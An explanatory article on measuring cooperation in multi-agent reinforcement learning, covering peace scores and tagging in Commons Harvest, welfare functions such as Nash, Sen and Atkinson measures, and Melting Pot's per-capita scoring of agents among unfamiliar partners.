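Missed shots don't change the peace score, although they use up the shooter's time and may drive other agents away from a patch. Longer time-outs lower the score even if the agents behave identically. A fining beam leaves its target on the map, so the score stays at its maximum. In games with a fining beam, the number of hits is a better measure of conflict.

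Time-out lengths differ between games. In *OpenSocialJax*, a hit sends the target back to a starting point and stops it from acting for 12 steps. The target then has to walk back to the apples. If the walk takes 10 steps, the target loses 22 steps in total, but the peace formula would count only 12.

When every removal lasts 25 steps and none runs past the end of the episode, the number of removals is (N − P) × T / 25. This equals the number of hits only if a single hit removes the target. In the versions of Gathering where removal takes two hits, there are at least twice as many hits as removals.

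The score also becomes less sensitive as fighting intensifies, because nobody can hit an agent that is already out. If an agent in play has a probability h of being hit in each step, it stays in for 1/h steps on average and then misses 25, so it is in play for a fraction 1/(1 + 25h) of the time. For ten agents, the peace score is about 8 when h is 1%, 6.7 when it is 2% and 5 when it is 4%. Quadrupling h from 1% to 4% therefore increases the lost time only from 20% to 50%.

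Dividing by N makes groups of different sizes comparable. An undivided score of 9 means that agents lost 10% of their time in a group of ten but 25% in a group of twelve. The average still does not show which agents lost the time. Ten agents can score 9 if each misses 100 steps, or if one agent misses nearly the whole episode. Demir and colleagues report peace and the number of hits made separately for each type of agent, which is how they noticed that most tags hit high-reward agents.

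### Three phases of training

The 2017 Commons Harvest experiment is the best-known demonstration of why peace needs careful interpretation. Perolat and colleagues trained a group of independent learners on an open map and tracked all four measures. They divide the results into phases of naivety, tragedy and maturity.

Apples were plentiful for roughly the first 900 episodes, and total return started close to its peak. The sustainability score fell gradually as the agents learned to head for dense patches. They also found no benefit in the time-out beam and stopped using it, so the peace score rose.

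Some of this rise may have come from a decline in random exploration. Agents chose all their actions at random at the start of training and 10% of them at random later on. Since firing was one of eight actions, random choice alone would make an agent fire in 12.5% of steps at first and 1.25% later. If the published curves come from the training episodes themselves, peace would have risen even if the agents had learned nothing about the beam. The remaining 1.25% would still amount to about 12 shots per agent per episode, so even agents that never fired deliberately would probably score slightly below the maximum.

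The collapse described earlier began around episode 900. Sustainability dropped sharply, and the harvest fell to less than half its starting level. Peace had risen before the collapse and fell during the recovery, so it was probably near its peak when the harvest was at its lowest.

Total return and sustainability began to recover around episode 1,500, as the agents learned to remove rivals with the beam. At first they did this when apples were very scarce, which let an agent take the apples its rival would have eaten. They then learned to do it when apples were less scarce too. Peace fell steadily, while total return and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels. By then, the orchard lasted for the whole episode.

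Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to a drop in the number of active harvesters. Each hit removes a harvester for 25 steps, so frequent tagging gives the apples time to grow back. If the peace score of a twelve-agent group falls from 12 to 9, only nine agents are active on average. This explanation fits a later finding by Willis and colleagues that groups of up to four preserved their orchard while groups of five to seven stripped it. Shooters probably harvest less too, because chasing and aiming take time, but the peace score does not include that effect.

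### Training without the beam, or with only one

To test the beam's role, Perolat and colleagues trained a group on the same map without the tagging action. These agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode, and their final sustainability score was much lower than that of the group with the beam. Yet their peace score was perfect throughout, because no agent could put another in time-out. The comparison supports the idea that tagging helped preserve the orchard, but it doesn't show whether tagging did so only by keeping the population smaller.

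In the experiment where only one of twelve agents had the beam, that agent earned more than the others by guarding a territory. Its position varied less than the other agents' positions, so it stayed in a smaller part of the map.

Like the agent in the single-agent experiment, the guard probably benefited from restraint because it could expect to eat most of what grew. Perolat and colleagues point out that people have also set up territories, both in fisheries and in laboratory versions of the game.

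A guard may not have to fire often. If it hits an intruder once every 50 steps in a 1,000-step episode, the group loses 20 × 25 = 500 agent-steps, and the peace score is 11.5 out of 12. If the others learn to stay away, the score could be even higher, although they are just as excluded. A group can therefore get a nearly perfect score either because it has no conflict or because one agent is keeping the others out.

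Agents that have a beam do not always use it to protect the resource. The language models in *OpenSocialJax* could zap one another, but every team still exhausted the orchard. In a mixed team, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped leaving apples to regrow because, according to its notes, they mostly went to others. The armed agent in the 2017 experiment solved this problem by guarding its patch, but its beam was 5 squares wide and either 10 or 20 squares long (the paper gives both lengths), while the *OpenSocialJax* beam covers only four squares. The 2017 agent also had thousands of episodes to learn, while the language models had five trials.

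### Is more peace better?

Demir and colleagues describe peace as a measure of how much agents' policies show defecting behaviour. This doesn't fit their definition of defection in Commons Harvest, which covers both taking the last remaining apples and tagging agents that have not defected. Taking the last apples doesn't affect the peace score, so a group can have perfect peace while all its members defect. Tagging an agent that took them lowers the score, even though the tagging punishes defection.

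A low score isn't a sign of success either. Perolat and colleagues estimated what agents earn in groups with different numbers of taggers and non-taggers, using policies from two points in training. With policies from episode 500, each agent that switched from tagging to not tagging lowered the others' returns. With policies from episode 3,000, an agent earned more by tagging whatever the others did, so self-interest led everyone to tag. But the average return with these policies was highest when seven agents did not tag and the rest did.

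This result depends on how agents behave when nobody tags them. The agents in the experiment had learned to harvest quickly, so removing some of them helped preserve the orchard. A group that had learned restraint could preserve it without losing any time to tagging.

In *Gossip Agents*, peace and returns rise together. Ten agents play Commons Harvest, each with a reputation between −1 and 1 that is added to its reward during training. Agents lose reputation if others see them eat one of the last two apples in view, stand where no apples are left, or fire at an agent in good standing. They gain reputation by leaving one of the last apples alone. Without reputations, the average return peaked at about 67 apples per agent and then fell to about 50, while the sustainability score fell from about 480 to 260. With reputations, agents earned more than 110 apples each, and all versions of the method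 were more peaceful than the baseline.

The baseline agents, which had no reputations, did not repeat the 2017 recovery. They trained for more than 5,000 episodes, well past the point at which Perolat and colleagues saw returns improve, yet they remained less peaceful and had lower returns than the other agents. Demir and colleagues also found that peace fell as their selfish learners depleted the orchard. The maps, group sizes and training details differ, so it is hard to identify the cause. But the contrast shows that more tagging does not reliably help a commons recover, even in games with nearly the same rules.

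### Punishment, predation and defence

A 25-step time-out lowers the peace score by the same amount whether the shooter wanted the target's apples, was guarding a patch, or was punishing the target for overharvesting. To tell these motives apart, a researcher needs to know which agents the beam hits, what they did just before, and what happens without the beam.

| Reason for tagging | Likely targets | What the target has just done | Likely effect of removing the beam |
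|---|---|---|---|
| Predation | Rivals near apples | Nothing in particular | More competition for the same apples |
| Defence of territory | Agents that enter a certain area | Crossed into the area | Others strip the guarded patch |
| Punishment | Agents that overharvest | Taken the last apples in a patch | Overharvesting becomes more common |

*Gossip Agents* addresses the first of these with punishment accuracy, the share of hits that land on agents with a negative reputation. Accuracy was lowest in the baseline and highest when the whole population shared its opinions. This version of the method also had the highest return and sustainability, but slightly less peace than the versions in which agents shared opinions only with nearby agents or not at all. Equality was lower too. The paper suggests that an agent with a bad reputation became a target for everyone and had little chance to recover.

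Punishment accuracy needs to be compared with chance. If agents with a negative reputation make up 60% of the agents in play, random fire would be about 60% accurate, but if they made up only 30%, the same accuracy would be twice the chance level. Agents lose reputation when others see them on bare ground, so almost all of them can have a negative reputation once the orchard is stripped. Accuracy would then be high even if the agents were fighting over the last few apples. An agent can also tag a rival with a negative reputation just to take its apples, and that hit still counts as accurate. The method also penalises agents for tagging others in good standing, so part of the improvement in accuracy follows directly from the training reward.

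A better approach is to estimate how likely an agent is to be zapped after each kind of behaviour. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) did this in a game where agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries grow faster when their colour is more common, so the group benefits if everyone plants the same colour. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so grey agents are usually free-riding. The researchers compared an agent's probability of being zapped while grey with its probability of being zapped while showing the most common colour.

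This comparison corrects for how common each behaviour is. Suppose grey agents make up 20% of the agents in range of a beam but receive half of the hits. Their risk of being hit is then (50/20) / (50/80) = 4 times that of the other agents. From their share of hits alone (50%), the beam would appear not to discriminate.

Vinitsky and colleagues gave some agents a module that learned to predict which behaviour the group would zap, and rewarded them for zapping in line with its predictions. Groups of these agents earned more reward than groups of ordinary learners. The total number of zaps did not noticeably change in the berry game, and it rose in a version of Cleanup. The researchers conclude that the gain came from how agents used the zapping beam, not from a drop in the number of hits. Judged by hits alone, these groups would have looked no better than ordinary learners in the berry game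 and worse in Cleanup.

However, a consistently enforced rule may not be a good one. No agent in the berry game preferred blue berries, yet some groups settled on planting them and punished deviations. A researcher can identify the rule a group enforces from which behaviour gets agents hit, but must check the returns to see whether the rule helps.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied groups of eight agents in a world with a poisonous berry that reduced rewards after a delay of 100 steps (*Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, 2021; published in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*). In some runs, eating the berry visibly marked an agent to the others, and any agent that hit a marked one gained 15 points. An agent that hit an unmarked one lost 20 points. The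 target lost 35 either way.

The agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked players. Hits on marked players then rose as the agents got better at enforcing the rule, and fell later as fewer agents ate the forbidden berry. Across 15 separately trained populations, more punishment early in training correlated with less time spent poisoned later (−0.79). Adding a second, pointless taboo weakened the correlation to −0.5, which was not quite statistically significant. Frequent hits early in training may therefore be part of how a group learns to avoid harm. A peace score would not have captured these changes, because the beam only changed points and players lost no time when hit.

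These results come from groups in which the researchers supplied the rule and rewarded agents for enforcing it. Without that rule and reward, agents may punish the wrong targets. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes language-model agents in a game where players contribute tokens and can punish one another. The agents generally punished higher contributors more, although a 32-billion-parameter model mostly punished low contributors. The option to punish reduced final-round contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the model's size, but raised them by about 12 tokens in the human experiment used for comparison.

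That experiment also tested for retaliation by correlating the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it dealt in the next. The correlation was close to zero for every model size (−0.13 to 0.12). In a grid game, a researcher could check whether agents tend to tag whoever last tagged them, since feuding and punishing overharvesting can produce the same number of hits.

It may also matter whether the victim or a bystander punishes. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) reports that groups of learning agents cooperated more when third parties punished than when agents punished their own partners, but that direct punishment produced the highest total reward. The group's return is therefore worth reporting alongside any measure of punishment.

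Removing the beam shows its effect, but not why agents used it. In a 2017 experiment, the group trained without a beam did worse, though self-interested tagging of rivals is enough to explain the beam's benefit. Training a new group without the beam shows what agents would have learned instead, while switching it off after training shows how much their current behaviour depends on it.

A further experiment could separate the effect of punishment from the effect of having fewer active agents. A researcher could disable the beam and put randomly chosen agents in time-out, matching the number and length of the original time-outs so that the peace score stays the same. If the orchard survived equally well, the smaller population would be enough to explain the benefit. If it collapsed, the choice of targets, the time agents spent chasing one another, or their learned avoidance of being hit must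 have mattered.

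## Combining total and distribution in one number

When one group earns more and another shares more evenly, a researcher choosing between them has to weigh the total against the distribution. Researchers face this choice when they rank methods and when they tune settings, and some use a combined score to decide which settings to keep. Training also requires a number for the algorithm to increase.

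In economics, a welfare function is a rule that turns a list of returns into a single score for the group. Choosing one means deciding how to trade total return against its distribution, such as how many points the group may lose in total so that its poorest agent gains one. With a single agent, there is no trade-off, because the sum of the returns and the lowest return are the same number.

### Two principles

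A good welfare function should go up after a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. It should also satisfy the transfer principle, which says that the score should not fall when a richer agent gives points to a poorer one without reversing their order. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) lists both as axioms of a fair welfare function. Its third axiom is anonymity, which means that swapping two agents' returns does not change the score.

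None of the four original measures does well on both principles. Total return rises with every Pareto improvement but stays the same after a gift, so it satisfies the transfer principle only in the weak sense of never falling. The equality score rises after a gift (as long as the total is positive), but it falls when the richest agent earns an extra point at nobody's expense. Sustainability can fall when everyone gains, for example if each agent eats one more apple at the start of the episode. Peace doesn't depend on returns.

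### The main welfare functions

- The lowest return is the return of the worst-off agent. Maximising it is the maximin or Rawlsian criterion, after the philosopher John Rawls.
- Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, (R₁ × R₂ × … × R_N)^(1/N).
- Sen's measure is the average return times the equality score.
- Atkinson's measure, from the economist Anthony Atkinson, has an adjustable aversion to inequality, ε:

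W = [(1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

Atkinson's W is the return that, if every agent received it, would be as good as the agents' actual returns. It equals the average return at ε = 0, becomes Nash welfare as ε approaches 1, and approaches the lowest return as ε grows without limit.

The table applies these measures to three groups of four agents.

| Measure | A: 100, 100, 0, 0 | B: 40, 40, 40, 40 | C: 90, 50, 30, 20 | Best group |
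|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 200 | 160 | 190 | A |
| Equality score | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | B |
| Lowest return | 0 | 40 | 20 | B |
| Sen's measure | 25 | 40 | 33.1 | B |
| Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | 25 | 40 | 43.9 | C |
| Nash welfare (ε = 1) | 0 | 40 | 40.5 | C |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 0 | 40 | 35.0 | B |

Each group is the best by at least one measure, and which group ranks first here depends on ε. Group A ranks first when ε is below about 0.085, C ranks first from there to about 1.08, and B ranks first above that.

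The value of ε sets how much more a point counts for a poorer agent than for a richer one. In group C, where the poorest agent has 20 and the richest has 90, a point for the poorest counts (90/20)^ε times as much as a point for the richest. That is 2.1 times at ε = 0.5, 4.5 times at ε = 1 and about 20 times at ε = 2. Someone who finds 20 times excessive has a reason to reject ε = 2, regardless of how it ranks the groups.

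Nash welfare compares changes in return by ratio, so doubling one agent's return exactly makes up for halving another's. Rescaling one agent's rewards also doesn't change the ranking of groups. For example, if an apple is worth 2 points to one agent instead of 1, that agent's returns double, which multiplies every group's Nash welfare by the same factor. Total return, the lowest return and Sen's measure can all rank the groups differently after such a change.

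### What Sen's measure weighs

The formula for Sen's measure hides its weights, but they are simple. For four agents, it multiplies the returns by 7, 5, 3 and 1, from poorest to richest, and divides the sum by 16. For group C this gives

(7 × 20 + 5 × 30 + 3 × 50 + 1 × 90) / 16 = 33.1

If you draw two agents at random, allowing the same agent twice, and take the lower of their returns, the average is also equal to this result. In group A, both draws pick a rich agent a quarter of the time, so the average is 100/4 = 25.

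All four weights are positive, so the score rises with every Pareto improvement. The weights also decrease from poorest to richest, so the score rises with every transfer from a richer agent to a poorer one. But the weights depend only on rank, so a point for the poorest agent counts seven times as much as a point for the richest, whether the poorest has 80 points or none.

These properties depend on the N in the denominator of the Gini coefficient. With the N − 1 version, which Wei and colleagues use, the weights become 6, 4, 2 and 0 out of 12, so an increase in the richest agent's return doesn't change average return times equality. For two agents, this product equals the lower return.

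The product of equality and productivity is best known from a simulated economy. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained agents to gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses, while another learning program, the planner, set income tax rates. The simulation shared the tax revenue equally among the agents. In one version, the planner learned to maximise this product. With four agents, the product was more than 12% higher under the planner's taxes than under a tax formula from economic theory.

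*The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reports equality and productivity separately. Compared with an economy without taxes, the planner's taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. Their product rose by about 31%, since 1.47 × 0.89 = 1.31. An equality gain of about 12% would have been enough to keep the product unchanged despite the lost productivity. Multiplying the two measures therefore involves a value judgement about how much productivity to give up for a gain in equality.

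Zheng and colleagues also trained a planner on what they call utilitarian welfare, a sum of agents' utilities weighted by the inverse of each agent's income before tax. Utility itself rises more slowly as an agent gets richer, following the same kind of curve as Atkinson's formula. How the existing tax systems compared also depended on the objective. The theoretical formula always scored higher on utilitarian welfare than a simplified US federal tax did, but it often scored lower on equality times productivity.

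### Testing the measures on one group

The next table shows two separate changes to group C. In one, the richest agent gains 10 points and nobody loses any. In the other, the richest agent gives 10 points to the poorest.

| Measure | Group C | Richest gains 10 | Richest gives poorest 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 190 | 200 | 190 |
| Equality score | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Lowest return | 20 | 20 | 30 |
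| Nash welfare | 40.5 | 41.6 | 43.6 |
| Sen's measure | 33.1 | 33.8 | 36.9 |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 35.0 | 35.3 | 40.3 |

Nash welfare, Sen's measure and Atkinson's measure rise in both cases. The lowest return never falls after a Pareto improvement or a gift, but it ignores the returns of all the other agents. It is 20 both for group C and for a group of four agents who earn 20 each, although group C earns more than twice as much in total. It also ranks four agents with 21 each above group C. Leximin, a common refinement, compares the second-lowest returns when the lowest are tied, then the third-lowest, and so on. It ranks group C above the group with 20 each, but still below four agents with 21 each.

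### Comparing groups without weights

On a plot with total return on one axis and equality on the other, group A is at (200, 0.50), group B at (160, 1.00) and group C at (190, 0.70). No group beats another on both measures, so choosing among them requires weighing total return against equality. A fourth group, with returns of 60, 40, 30 and 20, would be at (150, 0.78), below group B on both measures, so a researcher could rule it out without weighing the two.

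This shortcut isn't completely safe, because the equality score weights returns in its own way. Suppose one group earns 41, 41, 41 and 1, and another earns 60, 20, 20 and 20. The first group scores higher on both total return (124 against 120) and equality (0.76 against 0.75), but it has lower Nash welfare (16 against 26) and a lower minimum return (1 against 20).

A stricter comparison adds up the returns from the poorest agent upwards. Economists call the resulting line the generalised Lorenz curve.

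| Group | Poorest agent | Poorest two | Poorest three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| B | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
| C | 20 | 50 | 100 | 190 |
| 60, 40, 30, 20 | 20 | 50 | 90 | 150 |

If one group's sums are at least as high as another's in every column, every anonymous welfare function that satisfies both principles rates the first group at least as highly. Group B is ahead of the fourth group in every column, so we can compare them without choosing weights. When any two of A, B and C are compared, each group leads in some columns, so these functions do not all agree on how to rank them.

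### Zeros, losses and shifts

A geometric mean is zero if any return is zero. It is also very sensitive to changes in returns just above zero. If the two agents in group A with no apples each collect one, the total rises by 1%, but Nash welfare rises from 0 to 10. The mean may be undefined if some returns are negative, and if two are negative, the minus signs cancel, so heavier losses can raise the score.

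Researchers usually get around this by adding a constant. Mohamed and colleagues calculate

exp[(1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + max(0, Rᵢ + c))] − 1

where c is 5 in Escape Room and 0 in their other games. The added 1 prevents an agent with nothing from reducing the whole score to zero. This explains how their five-agent Cleanup groups, whose poorest agent earned nothing, could still have a Nash welfare of 70.

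The size of the constant added to every return can change the ranking. Each value in the table is the geometric mean of the returns after adding the constant, minus that constant.

| Amount added | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 40.5 | C, B, A |
| 1 | 9.0 | 40 | 40.7 | C, B, A |
| 100 | 41.4 | 40 | 45.2 | C, A, B |
| 1,000 | 48.8 | 40 | 47.2 | A, C, B |

As the constant grows, the differences between agents become small relative to their shifted returns, and the score approaches the ordinary average. Group A overtakes group B once the constant exceeds 80. Constants this large are realistic. In versions of Cleanup that deduct points for cleaning, dedicated cleaners can lose more than 200 points, so the constant would have to exceed 200 to make all returns positive.

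Replacing negative values with zero, as Mohamed and colleagues' formula also does, hides the size of an agent's losses. With c = 0, an agent that loses 10 points and one that loses 500 both count as having zero. Once an agent is below zero, further fines against it lower the group's score only through the points lost by the agents that impose them.

In Escape Room, the formula adds 5 but doesn't subtract it at the end, so a group that never moves scores 5. The best outcome for a single episode, with returns of 10, 10, −1, −1 and −1, scores 7.0. If the agents take turns and average 3.4 each, they score 8.4. A paper that reports such scores should also give the score for doing nothing.

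Sen's measure avoids these problems. It multiplies the average return by the equality score, which cancels the total in the denominator and leaves the average return minus half the average gap between agents' returns. It therefore works when returns are negative or sum to zero. The fined groups from earlier, with returns of 60, 20 and −50 and of 20, 10 and −50, have Sen scores of −14.4 and −22.2, so the poorer group correctly ranks lower. Adding the same constant to every return doesn't change how the groups rank.

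Nash welfare suits games where the agents' reward scales are arbitrary but zero has a clear meaning, while Sen's measure is better when rewards are comparable between agents but returns can be negative.

### Training for the worst-off agent

In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (May 2026), Gallego compared total return and the lowest return as targets in ten-agent Cleanup. A language model wrote the program that ran all ten agents. A coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly changed that model's instructions, feedback and helper functions, and kept a change only if it raised the target on separate test seeds. The table gives the average of two runs, except for Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model, which has a single run.

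| Model that wrote the program | Target | Total return per step | Equality | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total return | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lowest return | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total return | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Lowest return | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Total return | 0.87 | −1.11 | −371 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Lowest return | 1.71 | 0.94 | 137 |

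The choice of target metric changed how the agents divided the work. In the best Gemini program for total return, the lowest-numbered agents always cleaned, and more joined them as pollution rose. In the best program for raising the lowest individual return, the roles shifted by one agent every 50 steps. Three agents were on cleaning duty at any time, so each served 300 of the 1,000 steps.

One Sonnet run produced a different solution, in which all ten agents cleaned together when waste rose above 22% and went back to collecting apples when it fell below 8%. The coding agent added an explicit way to share the cleaning in all four Gemini and Sonnet runs that targeted the lowest return, and in none of the four that targeted total return. The agent's instructions included a suggestion to assign roles but did not mention taking turns.

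With Gemini, sharing the work reduced the total by only about 1%. The orchard's growth depends on how much cleaning the group does, not on which agents do it, so taking turns need not reduce the harvest. With Sonnet, sharing the work reduced the total by 18%, and which programs rank higher depends on the measure. Those that targeted total return had the higher total, but multiplying the reported averages gives them a rough Sen score of 206, compared with 234 for those that targeted the lowest return.

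One program controlled every agent, so no agent could refuse its turn at the river. The experiment shows that a fair schedule may reduce the total return only slightly, but it doesn't show that selfish learners would agree to one. The lowest individual return was also a noisy target. The same setup scored 295 on one set of seeds and 100 on another, so the coding agent increased the number of test seeds from 5 to 12.

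Gemma's result is surprising because targeting the lowest return also produced a higher total. Gallego suggests that the need to share work pushed the coding agent towards a clearer plan that a weaker model could follow. One run per target is weak evidence for this explanation.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with learning agents. They trained seven agents in Cleanup to maximise either the sum of everyone's expected returns or the sum of the logarithms of those returns, which is equivalent to maximising Nash welfare. The groups trained on logarithms ended up eating about 120 apples per 100-step episode, and the groups trained on the plain sum about 40. With the plain sum, only two of the seven agents learned to harvest, and the Gini coefficient was close to 0.8.

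The logarithm changes the learning signal by dividing each agent's small gains by its expected return. A point for an agent that expects a return of 5 therefore counts four times as much as a point for an agent that expects 20, which encourages the group to help agents that have fallen behind. Xu and colleagues also argue that this division reduces the noise an agent gets from rewards it did nothing to cause.

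A group that had fully learned to maximise the sum would have eaten at least as many apples as the other group. The result therefore shows that the sum was harder to learn from in this setup. It does not show that Nash welfare is a better standard for judging outcomes, because researchers can train agents on one measure and evaluate them on another.

### When agents favour different outcomes

Welfare functions also matter when different people train agents that later have to work together. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky. Two players each pick a concert and earn nothing if they pick different ones. If both choose Bach, the first player earns 4 and the second earns 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they earn 2 each. If they let a fair coin that both can see decide, the first player earns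 3 on average and the second earns 1.5.

Total return is highest at the Bach concert, with 5 points, while the worse-off player's return is highest at the Stravinsky concert. Nash welfare, the product of the players' average returns, is highest when a coin flip decides between the concerts, at 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 against 4 for either concert alone. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, all three measures are highest under mutual cooperation, so agents trained on different measures would aim for the same outcome.

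In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a 2021 working draft, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues tested what happens when players use different welfare functions. Each agent learned to cooperate in the way that maximised its own welfare function, and to punish a partner that defected. Separately trained agents that both maximised total return earned 3.87 and 0.97 per round. Two that both penalised inequality earned 2 each. When one of each kind played together, both earned 0. Both welfare functions are defensible measures of the common good, but each agent would have earned more if either had adopted the other's.

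Agents that accept several welfare functions can avoid this outcome, but others can exploit their flexibility. In a version where agents first announced which welfare functions they accepted, two flexible agents averaged 3 and 1.5. A flexible agent paired with a stubborn one always reached the outcome the stubborn agent preferred.

General principles don't settle which measure the agents should adopt. Stastny and colleagues compare four ways to choose an outcome, all of which are impartial and select only Pareto-optimal outcomes. One is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain. The table shows three further properties, assuming the agents can randomize between outcomes, for instance by tossing a coin.

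| Method | Rescaling one agent's rewards doesn't affect the choice | Removing a rejected option doesn't affect the choice | No agent loses when the available payoffs improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | No | Yes | No |
| Nash welfare | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lowest return | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the four methods has all three properties. In this setting, every method except total return measures each agent's gain over what it would get if cooperation failed, so Nash welfare is the product of these gains, not of raw returns.

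Stastny and colleagues score their own experiments with several welfare functions. For each function, they calculate how far the group got from failed cooperation (0) to the highest possible value (1), and the group's score is the highest of these results. This avoids penalising agents for pursuing a reasonable goal that the researcher doesn't share, but it does little to reward compromise. If the two functions are total return and lowest return, failure is zero, and the maximum for each function is the best value among groups A, B and C, then A and B both score 1. Group C has 95% of the highest total and leaves nobody with nothing, but it scores only 0.95.

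### One number or several

Many researchers prefer to report separate measures because no experiment can show how much total return a group should give up for equality. A combined score can also hide why a group did badly. Mohamed and colleagues report the lowest return alongside total return because their most productive configurations often left one agent with almost no return.

The argument for using one number is that readers and authors will weigh total against equality anyway. A reader who sees that Sonnet's total fell by 18% while equality rose from 0.66 to 0.91 has to decide whether that is an improvement, and will probably do so by instinct. Authors make the same decision when they select settings or call one method the best. If they state the weight they used, others can at least check or dispute it. Reporting the measures separately doesn't avoid weights either, because the equality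 score already contains some.

A paper can list the agents' returns in order, so that readers can calculate any welfare function, and state the values of ε for which each method ranks first. If one method ranks first for every ε from 0 to 2, there is little need to debate how much inequality should count. If it ranks first only below 0.085, as group A does, readers should know that its lead depends on almost complete indifference to inequality.

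Training and tuning don't allow this flexibility, because the algorithm needs one target. Researchers should choose that target before they see the results, or they could pick whichever weight makes their own method win.

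## Scoring one agent among different partners

Total return, equality, sustainability and peace all describe a group, but researchers often want to judge a single agent or the method that trained it. The easiest way is to fill every player position with copies of the agent and measure how the group does, though this only shows how the agent does with copies of itself.

A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how little this can reveal. The table uses the payoffs given earlier, and each figure is an agent's average score per round over a long game.

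| Agent | With a copy | With a constant cooperator | With a constant defector | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Cooperates first, then copies its partner | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Always defects | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

When agents play with copies of themselves, one that always cooperates scores as well as one that imitates its partner, even though any defector can exploit the constant cooperator. An agent that always defects scores lowest with copies of itself but highest with an even mix of cooperators and defectors, because these partners don't respond to what it does.

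In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) found the same weakness in trained agents. In two coordination games, agents trained on the group's average return did about as well among themselves as selfishly trained agents did. With unfamiliar partners, their scores fell closer to those of random play. They had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them.

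Agents that train together can also learn to depend on a fixed division of labour. To detect this, Leibo and colleagues use copies of a single trained policy for all the players, which tests what would happen if everyone behaved the same way. In a game about running chemical reactions, agents trained with one method did well as a group but badly on this test, because some had learned roles that only worked if others did the remaining tasks.

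The researchers compare the problem to one faced by a self-driving car company. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, so the cars need to work in both cases.

### The Melting Pot procedure

Leibo and colleagues' Melting Pot test suite measures how well agents perform with partners they have never met. The procedure has six steps.

1. Researchers pick a game and train agents in it for as long as they like, with any method.
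2. The trained agents form the focal population, which is the one under test.
3. The designers of the suite separately prepare a background population of bots. They train the bots with special rewards and sometimes link their behaviours with a short script. One Cleanup bot, for example, cleans only while others are cleaning.
4. A test scenario puts focal and background agents in the same game. In resident mode the focal agents are the majority, and in visitor mode they are the minority.
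5. The test draws focal agents at random from their population, so researchers can't assign each one a fixed role. The agents do not learn during the test.
6. The score is the average return of the focal agents, or focal per-capita return:

F = (1/m) Σ Rᵢ

Here m is the number of focal agents, and the sum includes only their returns.

The best behaviour varies between scenarios. These four come from the seven-agent Cleanup in *Melting Pot 2.0*.

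| Focal agents | Background agents | What the background agents do | What good focal agents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | Clean a lot, whatever the others do | Only eat |
| 4 | 3 | Never clean | Clean together, then harvest together |
| 6 | 1 | Cleans if at least two others do | Keep at least two agents cleaning some of the time |
| 2 | 5 | Start cleaning if enough others do, then keep one another going | Help to start the cleaning, then only eat |

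An agent that always cleans wastes time in the first scenario, and one that never cleans fails in the second, so an agent must adjust to its partners to get a high average. But in the fourth scenario, the best strategy is to get others to work and then free-ride on their effort.

### When the score rises and the total falls

Suppose three focal agents join four background agents in Cleanup. The table shows invented returns for three ways the focal agents might behave.

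| Focal agents' behaviour | Return of each focal agent | Return of each background agent | Melting Pot score | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do most of the cleaning | 80 | 140 | 80 | 800 |
| Take turns with the others | 100 | 100 | 100 | 700 |
| Never clean, and drive the others from the orchard with the beam | 150 | 20 | 150 | 530 |

The three behaviours rank in opposite orders by score and by total. When the focal agents switch from taking turns to exploiting the others, they gain 3 × 50 = 150 points and the background agents lose 4 × 80 = 320, so the total falls by 170 even though the score rises by 50%.

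*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan et al., 2024) reports on a competition in which 23 teams submitted agents for a final test on 51 new scenarios. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline. But teams with high focal returns often left the background agents with low returns, especially when programmers had written the agents' rules by hand.

In one scenario of Territory, a game in which agents earn rewards from land they claim, two focal agents removed the only background agent and shared the map. To do this, agents must first recognise their own side. The winning team's agents began by turning and firing a harmless beam in a set sequence, and assumed that any neighbour that didn't do the same was an outsider. In Cleanup, they lined up along the west wall to recognise one another and choose cleaners. The cleaners could switch to harvesting once they had seen enough other agents in the river,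 so background agents that tended to join in the cleaning could end up doing it for them.

*Beyond the high score* estimated how well each entry did in scenarios that required particular social skills, such as reciprocity, and in scenarios that did not. High-scoring entries stood out most in scenarios that required none of these skills, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocating and following conventions. The results suggest that general competence explains part of the high-scoring entries' success. They are weaker evidence of exploitation, because the analysis did not include background returns and few scenarios tested some of the skills.

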